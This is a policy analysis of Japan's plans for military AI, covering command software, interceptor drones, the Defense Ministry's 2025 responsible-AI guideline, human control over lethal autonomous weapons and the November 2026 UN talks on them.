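Both militaries also need common standards. If one labels a contact as a hostile ship and the other's software can't read the label, someone has to re-enter it by hand. They need secure computing as well, because the United States won't share its best intelligence with a network it thinks China can break into. The ministry plans to combine its own servers with commercial cloud services, and wants both security and national control of the data.

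Finally, the two forces have to connect their commands. Japan created a Joint Operations Command in March 2025, and the United States is upgrading its headquarters in Japan in stages. In its August slides on the alliance, the ministry lists improving both command structures in step with that upgrade as one of the main items to consider. Much of this work takes years, which is a better reason to start soon than the pace of AI.

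### Domestic AI or American AI?

The government also wants to keep control of its own command system. It is considering putting Japanese AI at the core and linking it to advanced American AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026). One candidate is a system from Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up. A week later, Kyodo reported that the ministry was studying AI from US companies to help SDF commanders analyze the fighting, choose targets and issue orders, according to Beijing Daily's *日本自卫队指挥体系或引入美国AI* (2026).

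The two plans could be combined by connecting American tools to a central Japanese system, but they serve different aims. American software would probably be the quickest way to match US forces, which have already tested systems from Palantir and Anduril in their units. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries began work on command software for the SDF only in fiscal 2024, and the SDF plan to start using it at the end of fiscal 2026.

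The Defense Science and Technology Board nevertheless wants Japan itself to develop and maintain the system, because it would be central to decisions about national defense. Former senior officials made a similar argument about missiles in interviews with the Institute of Geoeconomics. They feared that Japan would lose the freedom to make its own decisions if it depended on American equipment for every step from finding a target to hitting it.

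If US forces are certain to fight beside the SDF, compatibility with their systems matters most, but if Washington might hesitate, Japan needs a system that works without American permission or updates. A Japanese core that connects to American systems is a reasonable compromise, provided the SDF regularly practices with those connections switched off.

Drones have the same problem. Russia made three to four million of them in 2025, each with a few dozen to about 300 semiconductors, according to Keishi Ono of the National Institute for Defense Studies. Russia can't make enough of these chips itself, so it smuggles them in through China, Kazakhstan and other places. Japan would find that harder in a war with China, since its imports come by sea and China is the world's largest maker of commercial drones. Japanese drones with Chinese parts may be cheap to buy in peacetime but impossible to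 replace in wartime. The Defense Science and Technology Board therefore wants the government to help pay for more domestic production lines and arrange additional suppliers in allied countries.

### Two think tanks' strategies

Doubts about the United States also shape the two most detailed proposals from outside the government. The Institute of Geoeconomics published 20 recommendations in July 2026. The Japan Institute of International Affairs, a think tank with close ties to the Foreign Ministry, published *「インド太平洋における伝統的安全保障」最終報告書* in March 2026.

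| | Institute of Geoeconomics | Japan Institute of International Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Main idea | Wear down an invader over time and draw in US forces | Make Japan indispensable to the United States and the region |
| Command | Fewer intermediate headquarters; standard data links | A permanent Japan-US task force with one picture of the battlefield and one targeting process |
| Unmanned systems | Drone units in the Ground SDF; many boats and underwater vehicles | Cheap missiles and drones developed jointly with the United States |
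| Long-range missiles | More Japanese missile brigades; missile-carrying transport aircraft at bases abroad | US medium-range missiles based permanently in Japan |
| Cuts | Ground divisions and brigades, general-purpose destroyers, patrol aircraft | None proposed |

The Japan Institute of International Affairs hardly mentions AI, but the task force it proposes would need compatible software more than anything in the other plan would. The institute wants the US and Japanese militaries to share the whole process of choosing targets so that they can decide faster than their opponent. This would tie US forces closely to Japan's defense, but it would also make Japan more dependent on them, which is an odd risk to take when the paper's worst case is that Washington stays out of a crisis.

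The Institute of Geoeconomics deals with that risk more directly, because it wants the SDF to be able to hold out alone for a time. It is the only one of the two to say what Japan should give up. Its AI proposal follows from this, because software that passes information directly between the top command and units in the field would let the SDF operate with fewer headquarters in between. The cuts would free people and money, but the services that lose ships and divisions will probably resist them.

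### Does the buildup feed an arms race?

Chinese officials and state media reject the whole argument. In Huanqiu's report on the Iran analysis, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Japan of a "new militarism" and said the agreements made at the end of the Second World War forbid it to rearm. After the news about American AI in August, Chinese state television interviewed Akira Kimura, a professor emeritus at Kagoshima University, who called the three security documents unconstitutional and objected that the cabinet had adopted them on its own authority. He also feared that higher taxes for defense would hurt households whose real wages were already falling.

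China has an interest in a weaker Japan, and its broadcasters choose which Japanese critics to interview. Kimura may still be right about the cost, since the government has yet to explain how it will pay for its plans.

The claim that Japan is driving an arms race doesn't fit recent events well. China almost doubled its ballistic missiles between 2022 and 2025, while Japan didn't begin deploying missiles that could reach the Chinese coast until the end of fiscal 2025. China may have reacted to Japan's 2022 announcement of those missiles, but it was already building up its forces with Taiwan and the United States in mind.

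In the future, each side may see the other's long-range weapons as preparation for an attack and buy more in response. AI could make this worse if each side makes decisions faster for fear that the other will act first, because both would then have less time to check whether an alarm is false.

Advocates reply that weakness is more dangerous. In his foreword to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Defense of Japan 2026* (2026), Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi wrote that a serious crisis in East Asia could not be ruled out and that Japan had to strengthen its forces with more urgency than ever. Advocates reason that a government will attack only if it expects to gain more than it loses, so China would have less reason to send an invasion fleet if Japan could sink much of it.

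This reply is most convincing for defenses such as interceptor drones, short-range unmanned boats and hardened bases, which make an invasion harder but can't strike Chinese territory. It is less convincing for long-range attack drones, which the ministry listed in June among the weapons Japan could use for counterstrikes. These drones might deter an attack, but in a crisis they would also give China a reason to destroy them first.

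## How much human control do the advocates accept, and is it enough?

Faster software helps less if every attack must still wait for a commander's approval, so anyone who wants the SDF to match American speed has to say which decisions to leave to people. The Foreign and Defense ministries, both headed by LDP politicians, have made the main commitments about human control.

### What Japan rules out

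Since 2014, governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. LAWS are roughly weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision, though states still dispute the definition.

The fullest account of the official position is the working paper that Japan (2024) sent to the United Nations. Japan described the weapons at issue as ones that, once switched on, find, choose and attack targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". It wanted states to prohibit only two kinds of these weapons. The first kind can't comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), for instance because they strike soldiers and civilians alike. The second kind work "completely without human involvement", with no appropriate human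 judgment and outside a responsible chain of command. Arab News (2024) reported that the government said it had no intention of developing the second kind.

The scope of the ban depends on the word "completely". Suppose an officer activates a drone, confines it to one stretch of sea for two hours and lets it attack any warship it recognizes there. Nobody intervenes after activation, so the drone fits Japan's description of an autonomous weapon. It could still fall outside the ban, because a person chose the area, the time and the type of target. Japan recommended limits of this kind for the weapons it would allow.

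Japan conceded that humanitarian law doesn't mention human involvement as such, and gave two reasons for requiring it. A weapon operating without human involvement may not do what its users intended, and after an unlawful attack it may be hard to find the commander responsible. Japan added that fully autonomous weapons could not necessarily ensure compliance with the law, "at least in the present moment". Better software could therefore weaken the first reason, but not the second.

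The paper leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Japan wrote that what counts as "meaningful" may vary with the weapon, how forces use it and future technology. Some flexibility makes sense because a mine-hunting vehicle and a missile need different supervision. But the paper sets no minimum for the time or information the person in charge must have, so it is hard to tell in advance which weapons would lack meaningful human involvement.

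Japan also wanted to keep talks on LAWS separate from talks on responsible military AI, because AI has other military uses, such as decision-support tools. A program that recommends targets to a commander therefore falls outside the proposed ban, even if the commander relies on it heavily.

In 2026 Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi mostly stressed speed. According to PR Times' *Japanese Government to Explicitly Include AI Use in Self-Defense Forces* (2026), he said in May that the revised security documents would explicitly cover the SDF's use of AI. He argued that even the latest equipment is of limited use without rapid and accurate judgment.

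### How the 2025 guideline works

In June 2025, the Defense Ministry turned the UN position into a procedure, set out in a guideline. Gen Nakatani, then defense minister, said in the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025) that the guideline was meant to manage risk in research and development and to make the rules predictable for companies, so that more of them would take part and the use of AI in equipment would grow.

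The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) has three steps. In the first, officials sort projects by risk, based on whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability. Software that predicts engine failures would normally count as low risk, and the office running the project does its own assessment. If the AI helps guide a weapon, the project goes on to the second step.

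That step is a legal and policy review, which takes place before the project begins. Legal experts and the responsible offices check the planned weapon against two requirements:

- It must comply with domestic and international law. Among other things, the design has to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and include measures against excessive civilian harm.
- It must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement. Reviewers ask whether the design lets an appropriate level of human judgment intervene within a chain of command.

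The ministry cancels a project that fails. One that passes becomes a high-risk project and moves to the third step, a technical review of the prototype. Ministry specialists examine it before the project starts, before they approve the design, before testing and before operational use, consulting outside experts when needed.

This last review applies seven technical requirements. The first two, which matter most for human control, require designers to define the roles of the operator and the AI and to include measures against excessive reliance on the machine. The others cover data bias, reliability, safety, legal compliance and records for verifying the system later.

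This is a serious procedure for a new field, and the power to cancel a project gives it some force. But the reviewers all work for or advise the ministry that wants the equipment, and the guideline mentions no role for parliament. The ministry can also revise the second legal and policy requirement, which it says reflects Japan's "current policy stance", if international discussions produce ideas it wants to adopt.

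### Where the guideline stops

The guideline covers a weapon from concept through research and development. A finished foreign weapon has no Japanese development stage, so the SDF could buy one without the guideline's reviews. International law fills part of this gap, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether it would be illegal. Japan endorsed such legal reviews in 2024, while noting that each country chooses how to conduct them. A legal review would not necessarily examine whether tired operators trust the weapon too much.

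Command software is harder to classify under the guideline. If a program only proposes targets and an officer gives the order, officials could argue that its output doesn't affect a destructive function and let the project office do its own assessment. It seems more sensible to say that the output does affect one, because a proposal can determine what the SDF attack. Work on the SDF's new command software also began before the guideline existed, and for projects already under way the ministry promised only to consider each case individually.

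That exception matters because three of the four development projects that the Ministry of Defense's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) presents as examples had started before fiscal 2025. They include AI for unmanned aircraft and an unmanned combat support boat.

The Defense Science and Technology Board urged the ministry in April 2026 to make the guideline a precondition for designing and operating AI equipment, including command systems, and to revise it as the SDF gain experience. Under the guideline, units take over responsibility for managing risk once developers have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The guideline doesn't settle who may switch on an automatic mode in combat, or for how long.

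The ministry's guideline has another gap because it defines AI as only machine learning, meaning software that learns from data. A weapon that fires automatically according to rules written by engineers could need no review, although its operator might have no more control over it than over a weapon that uses machine learning.

### Interceptors for radar sites

On May 27, 2026, the Defense Ministry asked companies for information and proposals on interceptor drones to protect radar sites. It expects many long-range attack drones to arrive at once. The ministry wanted a system that links a radar, command equipment and interceptors. Ground equipment must guide the interceptors automatically, and the ministry excluded designs in which a person on the ground steers each one by watching its camera. Once the SDF have set up the system, it must need no more than two people to operate it in combat.

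This closely fits the demographic argument, because the system needs only a small crew, and private contractors or staff without special expertise would maintain it. The ministry wants the system in service in fiscal 2027, or in 2028 at the latest.

The notice doesn't state who authorizes an interception. Automatic guidance concerns how a drone reaches its target, so the crew could still approve every launch. They could also approve a whole salvo at once, or turn on an automatic mode and watch for mistakes. These arrangements involve people to very different degrees.

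A rough calculation shows how little time the first arrangement might leave. In a separate notice, the ministry's procurement agency described the targets as drones flying at around 250 knots. The other assumptions here are invented. Suppose the radar detects the drones 30 kilometers away, the crew has to stop them at least 5 kilometers out, and an interceptor needs a minute to get there. Suppose also that the drones arrive together and that the two crew members do nothing but approve targets, half each.

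| Attacking drones | Time per decision at 250 knots | Time per decision at 125 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 20 | 13 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 50 | 5 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 100 | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

A person facing ten drones could look at each track and perhaps call another unit, but with 50 fast ones, approval would become little more than pressing a button. The important decision would then come earlier, when an officer sets the area, altitude and speed at which the system may attack. A longer-range radar would help more than a third crew member because it would give everyone more time to check what is coming.

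Even so, this may be one of the easiest cases for automation, because the attacking drones carry no one and failing to stop them could kill people at the site. The main dangers are that the system mistakes a civilian or friendly aircraft for an attacker and that debris falls on someone. A controlled zone around the site, a list of known flights and a reliable stop button would reduce these dangers.

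The notice also shows a gap in the guideline. The ministry required a system that foreign forces already use and that has shot down drones such as the Shahed-136. Such a system is already developed, so the guideline would cover at most any further development that Japan pays for. The ministry did require companies to explain the risks and how the system would comply with Japanese law. It could easily have also asked how the crew authorizes and stops an attack.

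In a notice dated June 5, the procurement agency began a faster program for interceptors to protect bases and ships. The agency asked how many drones an operator could control at once, what a drone does when it loses contact and whether it warns of faults. Four models took part in trials, and the agency selected the Terra B1 for the Maritime SDF on August 25, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Japan selects Terra Drone interceptor for fast-track counter-UAS programme*. The maker, Terra Drone, said its aircraft was the only one to pass. Taking 81 days from notice to selection is impressive, and reasonable for a simple interceptor, but it would leave little room for the guideline's repeated reviews.

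Ship-attack drones call for more caution. In October 2025 the ministry asked for drones that could launch without a runway and find enemy ships using the ships' radio signals, image recognition or laser guidance. Warships carry crews, and a fishing boat or ferry may be nearby. If an enemy jams the connection, the operator can't correct a mistake. The SDF should require a person to approve the specific target, or at least set much tighter limits than for an interceptor over a radar site.

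### Deference and the strike on Minab

A person who has time to decide may still accept whatever the machine suggests. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) cites research on this tendency, called automation bias, which found that people defer more as systems become more autonomous. Operators therefore need to understand the situation well enough, and have enough physical and mental capacity, to question a suggestion.

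The ministry has anticipated this objection with its requirement to prevent excessive reliance. One possible tool it lists is a nine-question American survey that measures how much operators trust a system. But operators can express healthy doubts in a survey and still approve everything under pressure. A better test would be to insert false targets into exercises and count how many the crew rejects.

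Supporters can also reply that people make mistakes without AI. Japan argued in its UN paper that weapons with some autonomous functions can reduce human error and improve compliance with the law, provided people stay involved. That is possible, especially where software flags a school or hospital that an exhausted analyst has missed, but the software needs current information.

The US-Israeli war with Iran shows why that matters. According to Jiji Press, the Defense Ministry cites the war as evidence that AI speeds up targeting. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

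Nobody has publicly established the cause. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran the AI model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops Claude, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

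If people made the final decision, a ban on weapons that operate without any human involvement would not have prevented the deaths. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on the school, but it suggests how much checking such a pace requires. The lesson for Japan is mostly about its command software. The SDF would need a date on every piece of intelligence, someone with the authority to halt a strike after a warning, and a record of who approved what.

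### The constitution and the cost

Other critics object to the weapons themselves. In April 2022 Kazuo Shii, then chair of the Japanese Communist Party, criticized the LDP's proposal for counterstrike missiles. Japan Press Weekly's *Shii criticizes LDP's proposal to attack enemy's military nerve center* (2022) reported that he cited two statements to the Diet, Japan's parliament. In 1959 the head of the Defense Agency said that possessing weapons that threatened other countries in peacetime went against the spirit of the constitution. In 1970 a successor, Yasuhiro Nakasone, said the constitution required non-aggressive equipment.

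LDP leaders reply that counterstrike remains compatible with the exclusively defense-oriented policy. Shii's argument wasn't about AI, and it is weak when applied to an interceptor that guards a radar site. It applies more directly to long-range attack drones. Under the postwar limits on force, somebody must still judge whether an attack has begun and how much force is necessary. These are legal and political judgments that target-recognition software can't make.

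Shii also feared that Japan could join American attacks without being under attack itself. Shared networks make this a more practical concern. According to The Strategist's *Japan is pushing hard on autonomous weapons* (2026), SHIELD will have to connect to allied command networks and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. A Japanese drone might then find a ship that an American missile sinks. The government should decide before a crisis when the SDF may share such information, because a network can transmit it in seconds.

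An Asahi Shimbun editorial, *LDP must show how it plans to pay for increased defense spending* (2026), raised a simpler objection, calling the party irresponsible for proposing a major buildup without saying where the revenue would come from. Funding for unmanned defense is already rising, from 111 billion yen in fiscal 2025 to 277 billion in 2026. Defense News reported that the LDP's June proposal also called for Japan to produce some 80,000 drones a year by 2030.

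Advocates can answer that drones often cost less than the crewed equipment or missiles they replace. That is a reason to buy drones first if money is short, but they still need funding. Human control also costs money, because it requires realistic tests, operator training and independent reviewers. A ministry under pressure to deliver thousands of drones may find these easier to cut than the drones themselves.

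### The UN decision of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, the convention's review conference in Geneva told its expert group to write a document on how humanitarian law applies to LAWS. Governments left open whether the text would be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group has until 2028 to write the document and will recommend its legal form. Its previous task was only to collect elements for such a document.

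| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Conference decision | A text whose legal status stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference also endorsed the elements the experts had agreed on in September, including a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, a way to stop the weapon where feasible, and measures against automation bias. The experts did not count a weapon as autonomous if a person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment of attack. By that definition, a radar-site crew that approves each interception would not be using an autonomous weapon, but a crew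 that turns on an automatic mode might be.

Japan has long preferred an agreement that the major military powers accept. In 2024 it said the outcome needed "effective rules" rather than legal force. Its *Working paper* (2025) called for effective rules again, and since 2022 Japan has submitted joint papers with the United States and other partners, according to its disarmament delegation. 日本時事新聞 found no Japanese statement in the published documents of the November conference.

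A good argument for this position is that a protocol binds only the states that join it, so Japan could end up bound by rules that its neighbors ignore. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, but the United States, Russia and North Korea voted against it and China abstained. The drawback is that the convention works by consensus, so any one of the United States, Russia or China could block the rules Japan wants.

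A narrow treaty would also constrain Japan less than this argument implies, because Japan has already said it won't develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which called the conference a missed opportunity, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would not stop Japan from using autonomous weapons to defend a radar site against drones. The restrictions on other weapons would constrain Japan more, especially for drones that hunt crewed ships.

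The expert group meets next on March 1, 2027. If the cabinet keeps to its schedule, it will have adopted the new security documents by then, and Japan will have set out what it wants from military AI before governments agree on how much human control the law requires.
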